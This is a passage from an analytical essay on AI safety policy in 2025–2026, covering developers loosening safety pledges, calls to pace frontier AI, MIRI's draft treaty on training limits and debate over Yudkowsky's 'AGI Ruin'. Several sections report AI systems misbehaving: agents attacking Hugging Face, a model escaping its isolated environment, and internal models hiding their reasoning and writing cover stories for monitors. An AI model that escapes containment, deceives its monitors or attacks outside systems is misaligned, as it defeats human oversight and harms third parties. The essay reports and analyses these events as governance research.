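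METR counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final version and published one in August. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signers that had not published a policy by the time of METR's count. So roughly 60% of the signers had taken the easy step of publishing a policy more or less on time.

The promises to hold back are difficult to check, because each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. The promise to be open about testing also led to a dispute. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

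### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and added a clause about competitors. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would change the risks the world already faced, so its own safeguards might no longer make the same difference. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would stay more protective than the rival.

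These conditions are better than nothing, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every company had a clause like this, one careless release could lower standards at all of them in turn.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new approach as more flexible. A member of Anthropic's board wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

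*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the argument that replaced the pledge: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. An executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

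This correctly describes the ordinary race, since a developer that paces alone gets the worst result in the table. But it was equally correct in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic says it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, which hadn't happened. So it made the original promise partly in the hope that others would follow. That hope was partly met, since GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But others didn't copy the firm promise to stop.

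Anthropic kept a conditional version of the promise. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. This promise is reasonable for a clear leader, but in a close race every company can tell itself that another is ahead.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, which goes too far, because Anthropic kept some of its other promises and added new ones about publishing its risk assessments. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop because rivals were continuing, which is when such a promise is most useful. The withdrawal also fits badly with the company's promise at Seoul not to build a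 model it couldn't make safe enough, because that promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. The revisions may be improvements, since researchers do learn new things about risk, but a policy that changes this often can't give rivals much assurance about what Anthropic will do next year.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories, who included chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *More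 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that there were more than 1,200 signatories by the next day.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the developers did not ask for a stop or a pause. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, and argued that no single company or country could do it alone. They gave up little by signing, as did the signers of the 2023 sentence on extinction. But this request was more specific, and it addressed the right problem. In the second version of the game, developers who want to pace their research can't do so until they can trust each other, and tools for checking on rivals would help.

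OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for those tools. By 18 August it had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to meet demand for its new Astra model, which used so much computing power that the company had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

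Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any later promise about pace, which makes sense because evaluators could tell one company whether another was holding back. He says some forms of the second step are legally challenging and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Since laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, he says in a passage quoted in The Indian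 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He doesn't want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

The heads of other AI companies responded quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis expressed support. Musk first replied, "Dario is right" (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities is a much weaker measure than Amodei's proposal, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

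The two governments that matter most were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, and quotes the state-run Global Times calling Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of governing the technology. The complaint had some basis, because the essay also backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It's hard to ask China for trust while trying to cut off its supply of chips, although Amodei would say the restrictions make a slowdown safe for democracies.

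Neither refusal was quite final. Later in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House has also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei's second essay, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The hotline might be a start on the checking that any agreement about pace would need, even though it doesn't slow anything down.

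### What the companies did next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

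None of this strictly contradicts what Amodei and Altman had said, because both had called for slower progress, not an end to new models. Releases are also a poor measure of pace. A company can release a model it trained months earlier while holding back the next one, or make rapid progress internally while releasing nothing. Still, apart from OpenAI's halted rollout, customers and competitors would have noticed little restraint that autumn.

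On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading, after a public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The money could pay for much safety work, but investors mostly expect a company to use it to grow. In its filing for the offering, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. That warning gives its managers some protection if they later hold back. So does its status as a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other goals against profit. But shareholders can still sell if they dislike the result, and a falling share price makes it harder to keep staff who own shares.

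The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the pause commitment dropped in February. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed, and so did some accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. More than a thousand people signed within a week.

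Accelerationists and safety researchers can hardly want Anthropic to make the same changes, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of agreement about what to do. Anthropic's defenders could also say that the criticism was aimed at one of the more careful developers. If critics are hardest on a company that makes a promise and then weakens it, other companies may learn not to promise anything. But nobody could rely on companies' promises if companies could weaken them without consequence. A company that asks the public to trust its judgement because of its record should expect people to examine that record.

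On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said the companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. They also said that the models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

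Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would put profits first. The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But Pachocki, a senior OpenAI executive, had publicly admitted that the company could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, which is at least consistent with the report.

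OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The attack on Hugging Face came out of internal testing, which supports the point about internal models. If developers kept their best models to themselves, outsiders would also know less about how fast the race was going.

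### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, eleven days after the stock market debut, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which turns the idea of pacing into five principles for a law on frontier developers. The first three are risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Developers would have to assess a model when they start to train it or use it internally, without waiting for its release. The government could block training and internal use as well as sales if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

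The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a developer could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt.

Under the fifth, regulators would block models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power, but he leaves the levels to an agency and suggests no figures. This is a weakness, because the companies and the agency would have to agree on what counts as a matching improvement, and there is no accepted way to measure one.

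In the essay, Amodei asks for more than the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress weeks earlier. He writes that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He drops the draft's requirement of imminent harm, but wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. He is asking for the third version of the game, in which the government makes racing less attractive for everyone.

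He also said that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model for capabilities research. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay.

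Amodei calls a six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The effect on safety may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is so short because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the postponement.

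The 14-day wait might do more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that the proposed 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume that AI will soon greatly speed up AI research. But the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the numbers. Restricting what a company does with its newest model affects recursive self-improvement, which Amodei says he fears, while starting one training run later mostly doesn't.

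Outsiders also can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The blog notes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its filing of 26 October, and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, though that may have had more to do with index funds having to buy the shares that day. Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the rest, if their agreements allow it.

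OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future, and ask other developers to make the same commitment. They also say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests.

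This goes a little further than Amodei's fifth principle because it at least includes something to measure. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and argues for shared standards because pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. So within one autumn, the two leading developers had each slowed down a little on their own and complained that doing so alone put them at a disadvantage. That looks more like the second version of the game than the first. If racing were always the better choice, neither would have slowed down, unless the real purpose was to avoid another embarrassing incident or to look responsible to regulators and investors. Those motives may well have played a part.

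### Whether it helps to lead

Amodei argues that Anthropic should stay in the race because a careful company at the front can improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its ability to attract talented people can also influence them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in adopting the practice.

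There is decent evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one, and lawmakers later built on them. Within days of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to let evaluators in. Anthropic would probably not have had that effect if nobody had regarded it as a serious rival.

Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz concludes from this that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and that the company could do much of the good from second place. If the "top" that companies are racing towards is also inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the extra speed does more harm than the better practices do good. Practices that weaken safety can spread between companies in the same way. OpenAI's clause about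 careless rivals resembled one that Anthropic had written six months earlier.

A lead could also be useful because it lets a company slow down until the others catch up, which would be pointless for a company in third place. But the available leads are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. American developers are usually a few months apart, so no single company could gain that much time by slowing down. According to Mathur, Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, so even if all the American companies slowed down together, they could gain a year at most before China caught up, unless export controls widened the gap or China slowed down too. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier very far by themselves.

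Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

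Only the first of these is about the race. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. If he would, the obstacles are trust and verification, and Amodei and Lifland mostly disagree about tactics. If he wouldn't, ending the race would not be enough to make Anthropic stop, because Amodei also thinks Anthropic can succeed. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

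## How MIRI and its critics read the change

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI don't seem to have said what would convince them that this had become a surviving world. But their writing since 2022 shows that they have lost hope that researchers will solve alignment in time and gained some hope that governments could stop the AI race.

### From research to politics

The new hope first appeared in an article that Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He hadn't signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He said he would have backed a six-month pause as part of a plan for survival, but that there was no such plan. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would track every AI chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could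 use to train a model, then lower the limit as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The last point repeats item 42 of *AGI Ruin*, but his account of how outsiders reacted was new. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might kill everyone, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than what he had heard from the industry in twenty years. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.

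In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The organisation had changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky dropped that belief. By 2020, Soares had written that its latest research push had "largely failed". In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI, and they thought that was too little time for alignment research to succeed.

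Bourgon wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected. He had attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom while senators listened. He wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. But he called policy work "very unlikely to save us", and preferred it only because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

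Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote. She wanted MIRI to keep doing substantial research, and thought experimental evidence would persuade developers and government scientists better than philosophical arguments would persuade the public. She didn't expect much regulatory success within one to three years, and she was mostly right, since the American laws of those years required little more than disclosure. The events of 2026 also give some support to her view of persuasion. The arguments had been public for years, but Amodei and many AI workers asked for slower progress only after real agents had misbehaved.

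Soares was more worried about the kind of research people were doing than about its difficulty. MIRI (2024) also posted the update on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter quotes him as saying that what undermines his hope is that "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits". The commenter adds that some others at MIRI were much more optimistic.

### After the book

The new attention didn't last. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, people began using AI for work and for planning children's parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. In August 2025, *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), said that the speed of AI progress had caught governments and voters "flat-footed", but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe.

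Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes MIRI's bet that the public was tired of cautious, focus-grouped messages and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case plainly. The book's first part argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, the second tells a story of how it might happen, and the third argues for stopping. The "if" in the title matters because the book's only case for hope is that people can still choose not to build it.

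A year later, in *One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting" by giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. They noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January and that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. But they also complained that OpenAI came only "kinda-sorta clean" about its escaped agents at the end of July, and repeated the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that arose, were wiped out and started again over the summer.

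Other statements from that autumn are more hopeful. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Yudkowsky wished a happy "Coxon Day" to "all who will one day celebrate it". The Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) took this to mean that it wasn't too late to change course. The greeting at least allows for the possibility that people will survive. MIRI announced in an update that "the global conversation on AI has begun", and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a statement that policymakers had only recently learned of the danger. That is good news by MIRI's standards, but it also means the conversation began more than twenty years after MIRI thought it should have.

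Soares went further in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writing that a slightly weaker version of his view had "gone mainstream among AI researchers". The weaker version is that rushing to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. His claim is probably fair if "mainstream" means that many respected researchers believe this. But it would be too strong to say that most researchers do, because only 38% in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

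MIRI's people therefore think that public opinion and politics have become more favourable to survival since 2022, though they started from a very poor position. They don't think the technical problem has become easier. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) still described catastrophe as the most likely result if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. The 2025 edition of *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI edited after it became more hopeful about politics, still says that "this is not what a surviving world looks like".

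### The draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to existing AI that is safe. A coalition of countries led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to check.

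Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. This limit is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. Those laws only add duties for models above their thresholds. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and accept monitoring. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³ operations.

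Inspectors would check compliance mainly by following the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could see how it was used. A rough calculation shows why 16 might be a sensible number. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that in training, so 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

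or about five years, to reach the limit. A cheat who wanted to finish in three months would have to hide roughly 320 chips. That is much easier than hiding a modern data centre, but it still requires buying chips whose sales other countries are tracking.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* published an estimate that the computing power needed to match an earlier model might be falling 60-fold a year, much faster than many people had assumed. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about 13 months. If the fall were threefold a year, it would take about four years. The ban on research is supposed to prevent this, but it would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a few people can come up with a better algorithm without buying anything. Inspectors would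 have to rely heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The team has also published blog posts answering some obvious objections about secret projects inside member countries, countries that refuse to join, and training spread across many small sites. It compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance. It has studied limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which could let a data centre serve users but not train large models. To address the worry that China would never agree, MIRI collected Chinese statements since 2017 that show a willingness to cooperate on AI governance. These statements are some reason to open talks, but governments can welcome cooperation in general and still reject a halt.

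### Whether it is the missing plan

The draft agreement is written and public, so it meets the simplest parts of item 42. It also answers several of the first technical objections a critic would raise, which the developers' plans don't do for superintelligence.

But much of it is unfinished. In late 2025 MIRI (2025) wrote that there was "a ton of work still to be done", and that its team had mostly worked on high-level questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the relevant computing power at all. The draft also keeps existing AI available, but AI has advanced since then, and the best models of December 2026 can do much of the work of AI research. A country that stopped all large training runs could still use those models to find better algorithms, so the agreement would probably need to restrict their use as well.

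MIRI's plan has a bigger gap after the halt. In the 2024 update, Bourgon reported that Yudkowsky and Soares both think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would first make people smarter, for example by copying human brains into computers, and leave the problem to those people. Nobody knows how to copy a human brain, and one reader of the update thought it was many decades away. MIRI's full plan therefore depends on a political agreement and on people with enhanced intelligence, neither of which exists.

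I think it passes as a plan for delay, with an important part missing at the end. But it still isn't the mark of a surviving world, because the people with the power to carry it out haven't adopted it. MIRI, the small nonprofit that wrote it, was then trying to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025). The bills in London and Washington to ban superintelligence would commit each country to seeking something similar, but neither has become law.

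### Did Yudkowsky change his mind about item 4?

Item 4 of *AGI Ruin* says that "we can't just 'decide not to build AGI'", because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. MIRI now asks governments to make that decision, and in 2026 it published an opinion piece in The Hill urging the US government to lead a global halt. According to its *Announcing* (2026), MIRI was also pleased when the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson ended a public debate by backing a treaty against superintelligence.

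In April 2026 a reviewer on LessWrong went through *AGI Ruin* item by item and called item 4 probably wrong, citing Yudkowsky and Soares's own book as evidence. The reviewer argued that training a frontier model had become far more demanding since 2022 and needed the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people, so governments could prevent it for more than two years if they were serious, even if algorithms improved. The reviewer allowed that Yudkowsky might have given up on a technical solution and be trying unlikely options out of desperation.

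A commenter replied that the reviewer had overlooked the rest of the item, where Yudkowsky concedes that restraint can delay the danger and makes an exception for a complete worldwide halt in hardware and software progress. On this reading, a treaty could help a great deal by providing more time.

The commenter is right about the text. MIRI also tried to meet the item's own exception in its draft, which would control chips and ban research. Yudkowsky had the same aim in TIME, where he wanted the limit on training to fall as algorithms improved. Saying that ordinary restraint isn't enough is consistent with campaigning for an extraordinary kind.

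But the reviewer is right that MIRI's position changed. In 2022 Yudkowsky mentioned a worldwide halt only as an exception and left it out of his description of surviving worlds. Bourgon confirmed in 2024 that MIRI used to have much more hope in a technical solution, because an international agreement was so obviously difficult. So MIRI's people changed their estimate of what governments might do but kept the reasoning in item 4. The remark about straws is also partly fair, since falling hope for alignment was one of Bourgon's two reasons for the change.

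How long a halt has to last matters more than whether governments could manage one. The reviewer makes a good case that they could manage more than two years. But MIRI (2024) wanted to stop frontier development "for a very long time", until the world found a realistic way forward. If that means waiting for smarter people, it may take several decades, and the limits would become harder to enforce each year as training got cheaper. If Christiano is right that ordinary research can solve alignment, ten years might be enough. A halt is therefore more useful if MIRI is too pessimistic about research.

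### The charge that nobody could prove it wrong

In November 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to take over people's jobs, wrote a long criticism of the book (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Critics had told them that their work would destroy the world, and they chose the book as their target because they could find no standard statement of the argument for doom. Their main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares offer stories and analogies where readers would expect evidence, and that nothing AI does before the catastrophe could count against their theory. If a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it is too weak to be dangerous or is pretending, and if it behaves badly, they can treat that as confirmation.

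A LessWrong user reposted the criticism as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* and inserted objections into the text. Elsewhere, defenders of the book have argued that people can reason about a system that doesn't exist yet, and that asking for data on it misses the point. This is true, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as the premises. Some of those premises are about how training shapes a model's goals, which researchers can study now. The defenders also complain that when researchers produce bad behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss it as artificial.

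The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss that way, because nobody staged it to prove a point. The story in the middle of the book also has many copies of an AI working together without their makers' knowledge. But Yudkowsky and Soares warned that the story was only an example, so they can't claim much credit for the resemblance. The founders of Mechanize could also reply that the agents were cheating on a test, as badly trained software does, and were not trying to take over the world. Both sides can explain what happened in July, so the charge of being untestable applies to some of the optimists too.

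Predictions about the near future are a fairer test. The LessWrong reviewer concluded that four years of progress had matched Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected developers to train models on many short tasks, and people working with such models to produce the first big gains in science. Yudkowsky's usual defence is that you can know where a rocket will land without predicting its path. The reviewer answered that some people who disagree with Yudkowsky about the outcome did predict the events leading up to it, which is a reason to listen to them.

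The record is mixed. Before 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. By the earlier arithmetic, this favours Yudkowsky by two to one, which is modest evidence from a single result.

None of this directly tests the remark about surviving worlds. The remark appears in Section C, the last part of *AGI Ruin*, which the reviewer left unscored. The reviewer was from outside the field and lacked the experience to dispute Yudkowsky's account of it. That is a pity, because this claim is easier to check than most of the others. It concerns people, documents and institutions, which can be examined without building a superintelligence.

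A fair test of the claim would have needed a list, written in 2022, of what would count for or against it. Nobody seems to have made one, but MIRI's texts mention some of the things it would have included.

| Observation | Would count | Named in advance? | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people find lethal problems without prompting | Against the claim | Yes, by Yudkowsky in 2022 | Partly, though he might dispute its quality |
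| A public plan for superintelligence without an obvious hole | Against | Yes, by Yudkowsky in 2022 | Not from anyone able to carry it out |
| A worldwide limit on training, with chips tracked | Against | Yes, by Yudkowsky in 2023 | No |
| An "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt a dangerous project | Against | Yes, by MIRI in 2024 | Small parts of one, in the United States |
| Politicians discuss extinction before any disaster | Against | No, and it surprised MIRI | Yes |
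| Developers weaken their promises because of rivals | For the claim | Not as a test | Yes |
| A serious incident, after which developers continue much as before | For | Not as a test | Partly |

Bourgon proposed the "off switch" in 2024 as a fallback in case governments weren't ready for a moratorium. The June order against two of Anthropic's models was a small step towards an off switch, but one for the whole field would also have to cover internal use and apply in every country that makes frontier models.

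The observations MIRI named in advance are all hopeful, and most are very demanding. Yudkowsky named no smaller steps that would show the world was getting closer to survival, and no disappointments that would show he was right, so his claim could be consistent with a great deal of moderate progress. On 4 August 2026, MIRI's governance team published a way to predict whether warning shots will bring an effective response, but this was two weeks after OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack. Bourgon had at least written in 2024 that a major disaster short of extinction might alarm policymakers, and that groundwork laid beforehand would then be useful. The attack was much smaller than the disaster he had in mind, but it did alarm some policymakers.

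MIRI deserves some credit for admitting that the public and politicians had surprised it, which people who treat every event as confirmation don't usually do. But the surprise should also lower confidence in the 2022 judgement, which relied partly on a view of how people respond to warnings. Yudkowsky had spent two decades watching AI researchers disregard warnings, and may have assumed that everyone else would too. It is impossible to say how far his estimate should have moved, because he never attached a number to it.

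Mowshowitz shares many of MIRI's fears but draws a less final conclusion from the same facts. He sees the developers' lack of a plan for alignment as a very bad sign, but thinks the world could still produce one. In October, he wrote of their approach in *The Curve Bends You*, "The plan is no plan", but thought that the public and Washington were "waking up fast". In late November, in *AI #196*, he gave thanks that people were not dead, "nor do we yet seem doomed".
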